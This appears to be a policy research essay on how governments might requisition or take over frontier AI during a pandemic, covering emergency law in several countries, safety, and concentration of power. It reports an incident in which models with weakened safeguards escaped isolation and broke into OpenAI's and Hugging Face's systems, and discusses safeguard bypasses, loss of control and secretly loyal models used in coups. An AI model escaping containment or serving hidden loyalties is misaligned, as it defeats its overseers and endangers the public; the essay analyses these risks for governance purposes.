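The EU can restrict a model more easily than it can take one over. Under its AI Act, the Commission can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. If a model had helped someone make a pathogen, the Commission could try to remove the model from the European market without declaring a health emergency. This would put the EU on the fourth rung of the ladder of control, at least within its own market.

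National governments have the stronger requisition powers. The French health code allows officials to requisition services as well as goods, so they could demand computing time at a data centre in France. Spain's 2020 decree covered premises of any kind, which would include a data centre, but it has expired, so the government would have to declare a new state of alarm. In both countries, as in the United States, officials would have to connect the order to the health crisis.

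### Britain and China

The United Kingdom's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 counts a threat of widespread illness or death as an emergency. Emergency regulations under the act can provide for the requisition or confiscation of property, which would include data centres, "with or without compensation".

The act also has strict limits. Ministers must show that the regulations are urgently needed because existing law may be too slow or too weak, and the measures must be proportionate. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them, and they expire after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. During COVID-19, the government relied on older public health law and asked Parliament for a new statute, the Coronavirus Act, instead of using this act. It would probably also turn to other existing laws or ask for a new one before seizing a data centre, especially one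 whose American owner might be willing to rent it out.

Britain already treats data centres as critical national infrastructure. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, proposed to regulate the larger ones and let ministers instruct their operators when national security was at risk. Those powers would suit a cyberattack, or perhaps a deliberate biological attack that involved AI, but they are a poor basis for sharing out chips in a natural pandemic.

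China's powers are broader, and its recent reforms have mostly dealt with disease and disasters. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, lets governments at county level and above requisition equipment, facilities and sites. They must return the property afterwards and pay fair compensation. As it stood in 2020, the Infectious Diseases Law gave similar powers over buildings, vehicles and related equipment (Conventus Law, 2020). The legislature revised that law in April 2025, its first substantial update since 2004 (NPC Observer, *April 2025*, 2025).

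A separate Chinese law on public health emergencies took effect on 1 November 2025. It encourages officials to use modern information technology in their response and requires them to delete personal data promptly after the emergency ends, according to the National People's Congress's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025). China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 also allows the state to requisition civilian resources, but it concerns threats to sovereignty, territory or national security, so it would fit a biological attack much better than a natural outbreak.

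The wording of these laws may matter less in China than it would elsewhere. Wang and Chen (2021), in *People's Republic of China*, found that officials largely ignored the national legal framework at the start of the COVID-19 outbreak. Joint command centres of the Communist Party and the government directed the response with little legal standing, and China never declared a state of emergency. Some provinces added legal authority during the outbreak. In February 2020 Guangdong let local governments requisition private property and equipment, which prompted fears of official looting, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's Guangdong Passes Emergency Law Allowing Seizure of Private Property, Goods*. A Chinese AI company that received an instruction from the Party during an epidemic would be unlikely to challenge it in court before complying.

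### What stands on their soil

In Epoch AI's 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, the United States had about 75% of the recorded computing performance, China had 15%, and all other countries together had roughly a tenth. These shares are approximate because the survey covered only 10–20% of the world's total and companies have built several very large sites since.

American companies own most of the world's AI compute, but some of their chips are in Ireland, Germany, Britain and other countries, whose governments could requisition them. This would give those governments useful hardware, but probably not a frontier model.

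Developers run copies of their models abroad to serve nearby customers, so a data center that a government seizes may well contain some model weights. But a company can encrypt the weights, keep the keys elsewhere, and delete a copy remotely when it learns of the seizure. Officials would also need engineers who knew how to run the system. And a government that seized American property would risk losing its future supply of American chips and models, a large sacrifice for a few months of computing.

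Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so the British government could give orders to managers and researchers there, but the models run in Google's data centres around the world, and the parent company is American. France has its own AI developer, Mistral, whose models are less capable than the best American ones. China is the only country besides the United States with both very large clusters and developers close to the frontier, so its government is the only other one that could take control of a whole AI system, including the chips, weights and staff.

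European governments may not need to seize chips for scientific work. JUPITER, a publicly funded supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia processors, each roughly as fast as an H100 in high-precision arithmetic. JUPITER alone has more capacity than the entire COVID-19 HPC Consortium had in 2020. Isambard-AI, a public machine in Bristol, has more than 5,000 of the same processors. Officials could give vaccine researchers priority on either machine through ordinary instructions to its operators. However, Europe mostly lacks frontier models to run on these machines.

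### If Washington puts Americans first

The United States put its own population first with both masks and vaccines. In April 2020 it restricted exports of protective equipment. It soon exempted shipments to Canada and Mexico, but gave European allies no general exemption. It never formally banned vaccine exports, but federal contracts and priority ratings kept nearly all American-made doses at home in early 2021, and Canada got its first Pfizer doses from Belgium. In March 2021 the Biden administration agreed to lend Mexico and Canada about four million doses of the AstraZeneca vaccine, which American regulators had not authorized.

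America's allies behaved similarly when they had scarce supplies. Germany banned most exports of protective equipment in early March 2020, even to its EU neighbours. The EU began to require export permits for vaccines in January 2021, and Italy used them to block 250,000 doses bound for Australia. The EU was still much more generous than the United States, since its factories had exported about 77 million doses by late March. But no ally could reasonably expect the US government to treat foreign and American patients alike in an emergency.

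Access to AI is less scarce than vaccines were. A dose given to an American could not go to a Canadian, but a developer with enough chips can serve scientists in both countries. By the rough estimate above, even 10,000 scientists would together need only about $1 million of AI use a day, so a rated order for American researchers would leave plenty of capacity for researchers in allied countries. Rationing would become likely only if AI had to replace sick staff across the economy.

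Allies have more reason to worry about security restrictions than about shortages. After an engineered outbreak, the US government might decide that foreigners should not use models with strong biological skills, and an export control could cut them off in a day. The directive of June 2026 made no general exception for allies. Restrictions on vaccine supplies eased as production grew, but a restriction based on danger could last much longer, because making more chips would not reduce the danger.

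An ordinary contract with the developer would offer a foreign health agency little protection. It could not override an export control, and the DPA would shield the developer from liability if a rated order delayed the agency's access. An ally would need a promise from the US government itself. The Defense Department already has security-of-supply arrangements with Britain, Canada and more than a dozen other countries, under which each side tries to give priority to the other's defence orders. Governments could negotiate something similar for health research, with a list of approved laboratories and an agreed way to vet their staff.

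These governments could also ask a developer to run a copy of its model for them in a secure data centre on their own soil. This would protect them from a chip shortage in America or a lost connection to data centres there. But it would need the US government's consent, because another copy of the weights gives spies another target. The parties would also have to agree on who controlled the copy, since one that the developer or the US government could switch off would be no safer in a political dispute than access over the internet.

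As a fallback, a government could run an open-weight model on a public supercomputer. China's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can already answer at least some practical laboratory questions, though they may be much weaker than restricted American models at designing a vaccine. A health agency would have to test such a model in advance and check it for security flaws. Once the agency had its own copy, neither the American nor the Chinese government could withdraw it during an outbreak.

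## Would state control under emergency conditions make AI safer?

A government that took control of AI during a pandemic would probably make powerful models harder to steal or misuse. It would do much less to keep people in control of very capable systems, because that takes expertise and institutions that a government cannot build in a few weeks. The effect on safety would also depend heavily on whether officials took only computing power or took charge of AI development.

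Researchers call the worst failure "loss of control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) defines it, following an international safety report, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

### Taking chips or taking charge

Taking a fifth of a developer's chips for 60 days of vaccine work might delay a training run by about 12 days, but the delay would improve safety only if somebody used it for safety work. Officials would learn nothing about how to test or control the model. The developer's safety researchers might also lose some of the chips they need for experiments. If the order affected only one company, that company might cut corners to catch up with its competitors.

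Taking over AI development would give officials authority over safety, but it would also create new risks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways the world might handle advanced AI. Its ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful rule |
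|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies, light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rival states threaten sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In these ratings, a national project scores better than lightly regulated companies only on misuse, which includes biological attacks. So a government that had just suffered an AI-assisted attack might choose a national project to reduce that danger, but leave the risk of losing control of AI as high as before.

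### Protecting the weights

The best safety argument for federal involvement is that it could help protect AI from theft. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes five levels of AI security defined by the RAND Corporation. In September 2024, Belfield judged that no company had reached even the third level, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Like RAND, he thought companies might need government help to defend against foreign states.

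The government can give that help without taking over. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the security of frontier AI companies as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also asks governments to require developers, and the firms that host their models, to secure the systems they control.

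A single government project might be easier to defend than several companies. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, notes that it would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on them. But it would be a more tempting target, and foreign spies might attack earlier, before its defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China. That would still help prevent biological attacks, because terrorist groups are more likely than large states to want a model for that purpose.

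A natural pandemic would probably weaken security at first, because officials would want to give many laboratories access to the models quickly and might make extra copies of the weights. An attack that used a stolen model would give the US government a powerful reason to protect other models, but only after the theft. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend putting protections in place before developers build sufficiently capable systems.

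### One project instead of several

Competition gives developers a reason to hurry. Hastings-Woodhouse, who studied how to make a centralised government project safer, pointed out in 2025 that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was overtaking it. If the government ran a single project, it could set one standard for when to stop without worrying that an American rival would ignore it.

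Fewer projects also means fewer chances for a disaster. Suppose five developers each have an independent 5% chance of building a system they cannot control. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, so a single project would be safer even if its own risk were 20%. But developers use similar methods. If all five would fail together or not at all, their combined risk is only 5%, and a single project with a 20% risk would be four times as dangerous.

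Forethought doubts that a merger would reduce racing much. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation can slow several companies at once. Competition sometimes helps safety, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. If the United States combined its computing power, it might gain a longer lead over China and more time to pause, but China might respond by combining its own.

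A natural pandemic would probably not lead to a merger. An engineered one would more likely lead governments to put the same limits on every developer, which would reduce racing without a merger. OpenAI has already asked governments to help developers slow down together when safety work falls behind.

### The power to pause and the pressure to deliver

Stopping a training run is technically simple, but getting permission is hard, so Hastings-Woodhouse would let even junior technical staff stop a run immediately if they saw an imminent danger. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. The president could also order a halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis.

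Officials might not use this power in an emergency. The FDA kept its two-month rule for vaccines in 2020 partly because it had a clear standard and an outside committee. Officials who had just taken over an AI project would have no such standard or committee, and they would already have promised results.

But responding to a natural outbreak mostly requires models that are already trained, so the government could stop training new ones with little harm to the medical response. It could even use the idle chips to run existing models for scientists. Officials would mainly face pressure to decide quickly about access, such as which laboratories could use a restricted model. An engineered pandemic might be different, because officials could decide that they needed a more capable model before the next attack. Barnett and Scher warn that noticing and solving safety problems both take time, so a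 rushed project will solve only the easiest ones.

### What the government knows about pathogens

Federal agencies know more than AI companies about some biological threats, and they hold secret intelligence about foreign weapons programmes. This knowledge could help a developer decide which model answers are dangerous. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would have health, defence, and intelligence agencies work with national laboratories to set hazard levels for AI models. One of its examples is the set of biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs.

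A pandemic would make this knowledge more valuable, especially if investigators learned how an attacker had made the pathogen. But the government could share it with a few company employees who had security clearances, without taking over the company. Specialists might also have little time to work with AI companies in the first weeks of a pandemic. The classified test that President Trump ordered in June 2026 covers hacking, so officials would first have to write one for biology.

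### Safeguards, staff and outside testers

State control could also make models more dangerous if officials ordered companies to remove safeguards, for instance by lifting biology filters for too many people in a rush to help vaccine scientists.

A recent accident shows that developers cannot always contain a model with weaker safeguards. According to OpenAI, it reduced the safeguards on some of its models to test their hacking skills fully. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The test concerned hacking, so it provides little evidence about biology filters, but emergency officials would have less experience with such models than OpenAI had.

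If the government overruled a company's safety staff, those who objected most strongly might resign, and the project would lose the people most likely to notice a problem. A natural pandemic makes this less likely, since few employees would object to helping doctors. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal channel for dissent, modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel from outside the employee's chain of command would review each complaint, and a representative could speak for an employee who wanted to remain anonymous. This might persuade some worried staff to stay.

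Secrecy is a further risk. Forethought argues that a single project would leave fewer independent experts able to expose bad practice. Companies already share some models with outside testers, but Conner notes it is unclear whether the administration's unpublished framework stops them from sharing models with foreign governments. Officials would have little excuse for more secrecy after a natural outbreak. After an engineered one, they could reasonably keep some test results secret, because the results might help the next attacker, but they could still give testers with security clearances access to the model.

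### How rival states might respond

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a national race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task, would defeat its own purpose. Supporters of a race assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If they are right, a rival would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. Losing control of superintelligence would also threaten the state that built it, and even a successful project could give its leaders enough power to undermine democracy.

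The two researchers conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back if it expected the other to do the same. Suppose a state assigns a value of 10 to mutual restraint, 6 to racing alone, 3 to both states racing, and 0 to holding back while its rival races. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 6*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above 3/7, or about 43%. If racing alone were worth 12, racing would always be better, and the states would face a prisoner's dilemma, which is much harder to escape.

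In this example, a sudden American takeover of AI companies could start a race by changing what China expects. If China lowered its estimate of the chance of American restraint from 60% to 30%, racing would become its better choice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into war.

Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that AI would give its makers a decisive military advantage. If the advantage were more gradual, China would have less reason to attack, but the United States would also have less reason to race.

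A modest order for vaccine computing should not provoke anyone, particularly if the government published a list of the projects it supported. A takeover of the leading developers would look very different, even if officials said it was for public health, because vaccine research does not require a takeover. Belfield suggests a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, partly because other countries might find it less threatening. But he would begin with a pilot project and expand it gradually, and he thinks building such institutions could take years or decades, which is longer than an outbreak would allow.

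### Which protections could wait for the outbreak?

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a centralised project. She does not say how quickly a government could set them up, so the division below is an estimate.

| Proposed feature | Possible in the first weeks | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent reports of danger | A secure channel and a list of contacts | Tests that detect dangerous abilities |
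| Power to pause | An official who can stop a training run | Agreed limits, and practice |
| Board with binding authority | An advisory panel | An act of Congress and qualified members |
| Audit and risk monitoring | A few borrowed specialists | A permanent team with legal powers |
| Unit to follow rival states' AI | A small team of diplomats and analysts | Plans for theft, threats and attacks |
| Ways to verify international agreements | Very little | Years of research, some of it on chips |
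| Limits on AI doing AI research | A freeze on new permissions for AI systems | Agreed limits and a plan for safety research |

The reporting channel is the easiest to set up because the government could adapt an existing one. American agencies have used a system called CRITIC since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time these warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But a fast channel helps only if staff know what to report, and tests for AI's most dangerous abilities are still immature.

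The board would be the hardest to set up quickly. Its members would vote before the project trained a large model, used it internally or gave it new permissions, and the most serious decisions would need more than a simple majority. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing members the way the government does for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, where the president nominates up to five experts, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. Congress can act quickly in a crisis, but appointments take longer. Congress created a special inspector general for pandemic recovery in March 2020, and the Senate did not confirm anyone to the post until June.

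Before each stage, the project's engineers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its next use. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. A project that followed the rule strictly would have to pause often. If officials adopted the rule during an outbreak, they might abandon it the first time it delayed something they wanted.

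The November proposal for hazard levels would also take too long to start during an outbreak, because it gives agencies six months to publish the levels. It would then place independent examiners inside AI companies, much as the Pentagon stations inspectors in weapons factories. The government could begin that work now, while the companies remain private.

### Is the government ready?

Wasil and colleagues recommended in 2024 that the government place auditors inside AI companies, train hotline staff to recognise AI emergencies, and hold regular drills. A year later, Egan, Michaels and Withers found that most technical expertise in advanced AI was still in a handful of companies, and that voluntary agreements to share information with the government already faced obstacles. Their paper, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, recommended regular exercises with companies and more money for the Center for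 AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models.

Since then, the government has shown that it can act quickly, but not that it can judge risks well. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, recounts that the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came about after Amazon's security researchers reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards and Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary. About a day later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that, according to the company, gave no specific details of the danger. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency with a standard process for checking such claims and choosing a proportionate response. Tucker (2026) reported in August, in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, that lawmakers had criticised the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

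A disease outbreak would test governments on a crisis they are better prepared for than a loss of control over AI. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) examined what governments would have to do in different AI crises, such as shutting down a model or coordinating with other countries. The researchers judged that most of these tasks would need preparation. Existing institutions could handle some of the work in biological and cyber crises, but much less in a loss of control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities assessed, so the response could fail if one were missing. The study was a small pilot that covered only 13 of 65 capabilities. The researchers did the ratings themselves and treat the results as provisional.

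China has a more unified emergency system on paper. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the country classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national standards committee has adapted the four-stage emergency process for AI. But officials largely ignored the national legal framework early in the COVID-19 outbreak, so they might not follow the plan in an AI emergency either.

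Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit breakers" that stop AI systems when their interactions get out of control, much as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. He thinks governments could introduce these now with little political difficulty. A system that deliberately resisted control might require harsher measures, such as cutting off data centres, networks or even electricity, and officials would need to settle in advance who could authorise them. A pandemic would make such a shutdown more dangerous, because hospitals and drug suppliers would already be under strain. Switching AI off would also be harder if the government relied on it heavily to fight the disease.

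## Would emergency control outlast the pandemic and concentrate power?

Most emergency controls over AI would probably end within a few years of a pandemic, judging by what happened after COVID-19. The greater danger is what leaders could do while the controls were in force. A government that controlled the most capable models could rely less on officials and soldiers, whose refusal to obey is one of the main checks on a leader. Exclusive control of a model would add to this danger, but an order to prioritize vaccine research would hardly do so.

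### The ratchet

The best-known account of why emergency powers last is *Crisis and Leviathan*, a 1987 book by the economist Robert Higgs. He argued that government grows during a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but never all the way back. He called this the ratchet effect. The Independent Institute, which published a later edition, summarizes the cause as a series of crises that wore down the traditional barriers to government growth. People who have lived with a control get used to it and object less to the next one.

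The DPA partly fits the theory. Its requisition power soon lapsed, but Congress has kept renewing the priority powers it created for the Korean War. Similarly, the government returned the railways to their owners in 1920, but under a law that gave federal regulators more say over rates.

Econlib (2014) quotes another economist, Tyler Cowen, who objects that Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also growing well before 1914. Much of the government growth that followed crises might therefore have happened anyway, and much state control of AI might likewise come without a pandemic.

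Higgs replies, in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, that economists focus too much on government spending and too little on the scope and power of government, which are harder to quantify. This is a fair point about AI, since an order to change a model might require almost no spending. But it also makes his theory harder to test.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

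In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. For example, if a democracy normally had a 4% chance of eroding in a given year, the chance would be 7% during an emergency. An earlier version of the study, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), put the increase at 59%, so the estimate is not very stable.

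The earlier version also compared an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of an illness and also make it worse. Leaders who already want more power may declare emergencies more readily, in which case the emergency is only part of the cause. The result is also hard to apply to the United States. Goitein notes that the constitutions of at least 178 countries provide for emergency rule, while the US Constitution does not, and most US emergency powers come from ordinary laws.

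*Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) scored 144 countries' responses to COVID-19 from March to December 2020 on seven kinds of violation of democratic standards, such as discriminatory rules, police violence and restrictions on the media. It did not count ordinary lockdowns. Only 14 countries had no violations. In 51, governments imposed emergency measures without a time limit, and in 29 the legislature largely lost its ability to hold the executive to account.

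These violations did not seem to save lives. Edgell and colleagues found no relationship between a country's overall score and its reported deaths, even after adjusting for age, health spending and the level of democracy before the pandemic. Reported deaths are a poor measure where governments control the press, but the overall result was similar for excess deaths, which were available for fewer countries.

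Countries' scores for the violations improved in 55 countries and worsened in 14 between the spring and the end of 2020. By the second quarter of 2021, 83 countries had no violations or only minor ones, up from 48 a year earlier, according to *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience*. A review of the research, *COVID-19 and democracy*, found mixed results. Some scholars concluded that the pandemic sped up the growth of executive power already under way in countries such as Hungary, India and El Salvador, while others saw no such effect in the Czech Republic and Slovakia.

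Hungary is the clearest case of emergency powers outlasting the pandemic. In May 2022, as the government prepared to end its pandemic emergency, it declared a new one over the war in Ukraine and kept ruling by decree.

### Who held executives back?

Ginsburg and Versteeg (2020), in *The Bound Executive*, surveyed more than 100 countries and found that other institutions had constrained national leaders more than most theories of emergency rule predict. Courts made governments follow the proper procedure for declaring an emergency and weighed restrictions on rights against public health. *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive*, by the same two scholars, adds that courts also supervised decisions to postpone elections. Legislatures passed new laws for the crisis, and local governments resisted orders they disliked.

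The survey covered only the first months of the pandemic, so it provides little evidence of how long emergency powers lasted. Ginsburg and Versteeg explain its findings by arguing that leaders are more constrained in a pandemic than in a war or an invasion, because a pandemic moves slowly, information is scattered, and national governments need local ones to carry out their policies.

Control of AI would lack most of these features even in a natural pandemic. A president could send an order to a cloud company without the help of state governors, and few outsiders would have the information to judge the order. An engineered pandemic would also be a national security crisis, and Ginsburg and Versteeg expect courts and legislatures to restrain leaders least in that kind of crisis.

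Many American states limited their governors' emergency powers during the COVID-19 pandemic. At least 47 considered new limits between 2020 and 2022, and more than two dozen adopted some, according to a count cited by *Reason*. Some laws put time limits on emergencies or required legislators to approve extensions. Schwab (2026) argues in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* that many legislatures went too far and stripped governors of powers they will need in the next crisis.

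This backlash is good evidence that emergency powers do not always outlast the emergency. However, legislators were reacting to closed businesses and churches, which voters noticed at once. Few voters would notice if the government kept 10% of a data centre for an extra year.

### A health power with another aim

The Title 42 border expulsions show how officials can use a disease to justify something they already wanted to do. A 1944 public health law lets the government keep out people who might bring in a disease. According to Neuman (2025), in *The Afterlife of "Title 42"*, nobody had used the law this way before 2020.

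The Migration Policy Institute's *Title 42 Postmortem* recounts that some in the first Trump administration had suggested using the law against migrants before the pandemic, but Cabinet secretaries resisted because they saw no health justification. COVID-19 provided that justification, and in March 2020 the CDC issued an order that let border officers expel migrants immediately, usually without asking whether they needed asylum. Officers carried out nearly three million expulsions over three years, though they expelled many people more than once.

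Joe Biden promised during his campaign to end the Title 42 policy. As president he kept the policy in place, and his administration carried out more expulsions than Trump's had. It announced in April 2022 that it would end the policy, but Republican-led states went to court to stop it. That November a federal judge declared the policy illegal, partly because the government had not explained the health reasons well enough. The Supreme Court then delayed the end again, as CBS News reported. The expulsions stopped on 11 May 2023, when the public health emergency ended, according to a later note in the American Immigration Council's *A Guide to Title 42 Expulsions at the Border* (2022).

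Neuman calls the health argument a pretext. It had some basis in March 2020, when crowded border stations could have spread the virus, but it became much weaker once vaccines were available. He also notes that higher courts never settled whether the policy was legal, and that the regulation behind it was still in force in 2025. President Trump has since suspended asylum access at the southern border through other directives, and the Supreme Court has agreed to hear a case about them, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court takes up case over Trump effort to suspend asylum access*.

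An outbreak could likewise give a justification to officials who already want AI companies to drop their limits on how the government uses their models. The Pentagon wanted this in 2026 without an outbreak to cite as a reason. Title 42 also suggests that such a power may survive a change of president, because the next president may find it useful.

### Where the courts stepped in

In September 2020, the CDC banned most evictions for unpaid rent, reasoning that people who lost their homes would crowd together and spread the virus. Congress extended the ban by a month, and the CDC then extended it several more times. The Supreme Court let it stand in June 2021 by five votes to four, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh, one of the five, wrote that the ban would need a new law to continue past July. Congress didn't pass one, but the CDC issued a slightly narrower ban anyway, and the Court blocked it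 on 26 August by six votes to three.

The Court moved faster against the workplace vaccine rule. In November 2021, the federal agency for workplace safety told employers with at least 100 workers to require vaccination or weekly tests and masks. The rule covered about 84 million people. The Court blocked it ten weeks later, again by six to three, because the agency could regulate dangers at work but not public health in general. The same day, the Court allowed a vaccine requirement for staff at health facilities that take federal money, which was much more closely tied to patients' safety.

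The courts did stop officials from stretching their powers, but by then the eviction ban had been in force for most of a year. They could also act only because landlords, who were losing rent, sued. An AI company that received generous payment, or access to its competitors' chips, might have no reason to sue, and citizens worried about how the government was using the company's model might not have the legal right to.

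### When the COVID-19 powers ended

| Power | Start | End or latest extension |
|---|---|---|
| Public health emergency | 31 January 2020 | Ended 11 May 2023, after repeated 90-day renewals |
| National emergency | 13 March 2020 | Ended 10 April 2023, when Biden signed a resolution from Congress |
| Legal immunity for makers of COVID-19 products | March 2020 | Extended in December 2024 to the end of 2029 |
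| Title 42 expulsions | 20 March 2020 | Ended 11 May 2023 |
| Export limits on protective equipment | April 2020 | Expired 30 June 2021, after two extensions |
| CDC eviction ban | 4 September 2020 | Blocked 26 August 2021 |
| Workplace vaccine rule | 5 November 2021 | Blocked 13 January 2022 |

The export limits are the closest precedent for an order about chips, because they also used the DPA's allocation power. They expired after about 15 months. The longest-lasting measure in the table protects companies, which have no reason to ask the government to end it. An AI company that gained legal immunity or priority for scarce chips in a pandemic might likewise want the emergency terms to continue.

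### Why a model is different from a ventilator

Unlike surplus ventilators, which waste money but can't help a government rule, a frontier model is useful for almost anything. Officials who obtained one to search for drugs could use it the next day to read intercepted messages or plan an election campaign, and the change might leave no visible trace.

Leaders normally need many other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusals also matter in less dramatic cases. Cabinet secretaries held up the border expulsions until COVID-19 arrived, and the head of the FDA refused to weaken its two-month rule for vaccines.

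Suppose an unlawful order needs the cooperation of twenty officials, each of whom is 90% likely to obey. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If the leader replaces fifteen of them with AI that always obeys, only five people can refuse, and the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Real officials influence each other, so these numbers are only illustrative, but replacing officials with obedient AI still leaves fewer people who could refuse.

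*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a regime can never be certain its human supporters will stay loyal, while AI supporters could be permanently loyal. AI could also search huge amounts of data for dissenters. The same surveillance could help catch bioterrorists, so a government might find it easy to introduce after an engineered pandemic.

Today's AI agents can do a great deal of office and computer work, but they cannot police a city, so a leader who tried to seize power now would still need soldiers and police. A power seizure is therefore a bigger concern for a pandemic several years from now than for one next month.

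### Three routes to a coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. They think this could happen even in an established democracy.

One way power could become concentrated is through AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. A head of government or military commander could replace people with systems that answer only to him. Emergency control could start this process without anyone intending it. If disease kept much of the civil service at home, agencies might hand its work to AI and never bring the people back. This would become dangerous if officials also ordered the developer to remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful or illegal requests, which a contract for ordinary access would leave in place.

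Another route is secret loyalty, in which someone who helps build a model trains it to serve a particular person while appearing to behave normally. Other developers or agencies might then use the model widely, even in weapons, without knowing about the loyalty. A priority order would not give officials this opportunity, because it gives them no role in training. A government takeover or an order to retrain a model in secret would. But company insiders already have access to training, so a takeover might only change who could do it. A takeover could also reduce the risk if it brought in independent inspectors.

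The last is exclusive access, in which a few people can use a model far more capable than anything available to their opponents. The model might help them plan, persuade, break into computers or design weapons. Emergency control after an engineered pandemic could lead to exclusive access quite directly if officials withdrew a model from the public but kept using it themselves. If they withdrew the whole model rather than just its biology abilities, they alone would also have its skills in hacking and strategy.

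| Emergency measure | Open loyalty | Secret loyalty | Exclusive access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority access to a public model | Little | None | None |
| Some chips reserved for research | Little | None | Little |
| Order to remove a model's refusals | Large | Some, if officials control the retraining | Some |
| Model withdrawn from everyone but the government | Some | Little | Large |
| Government takeover of a leading developer | Large | Large | Large |

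The ratings in the table are rough judgements about how much each measure would add to the danger. They suggest that the orders most useful in a natural pandemic are also the safest politically. The worst combination is a government takeover under a leader who already wants to escape legal limits and would have the pandemic as an excuse.

### If power stays with the companies

Keeping the government out would not remove the risk of concentrated power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a few AI companies, or even one, could acquire abilities usually associated with states, such as advanced cyberweapons and intelligence analysis, without any democratic checks. In one of its scenarios, a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the next model before anyone outside knows what it can do, and gradually use it to gain power.

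Secret loyalty and exclusive access are therefore dangers in companies as well as in governments. Voters cannot remove a chief executive, and a company can hide its internal use of AI more easily than an agency that answers to Congress can. These are good reasons for the government to inspect AI companies, with or without a pandemic.

The danger of AI companies gaining too much power is a much weaker argument for a takeover. In 2026 the government could force a leading developer to withdraw its models within hours, and no AI company had an army or a way to resist a court order for long. Companies also need chips, electricity and customers, and they watch each other closely. If the government took control of them, it would add their technology to its existing power over police, soldiers and taxes. Hadshar and Davidson oppose merging Western AI projects largely for this reason.

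That balance could change if one company got far ahead of the others, and emergency policy could help it do so. A government in a hurry might give its favourite developer a large contract, legal immunity and competitors' chips, which would concentrate power in the company and in the officials who depended on it. The plan in *AI 2027* to give one developer its rivals' data centres would concentrate power in this way.

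Government inspectors and private developers can check each other only if they remain separate. The government can stop a dangerous company as long as it does not rely on that company for everything. If the government cannot take a company's model, the company can refuse to help with something illegal. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance was a small example of a private check on the state, whatever one thinks of the Pentagon's reasons.

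### Ending the powers on time

A sunset clause is the simplest safeguard, and it would have improved the emergency measures in the 51 countries that set no time limit. But an end date does little to limit emergency power if whoever holds that power can renew it. US health secretaries kept renewing the COVID-19 emergency until 2023, and US presidents have renewed a national emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

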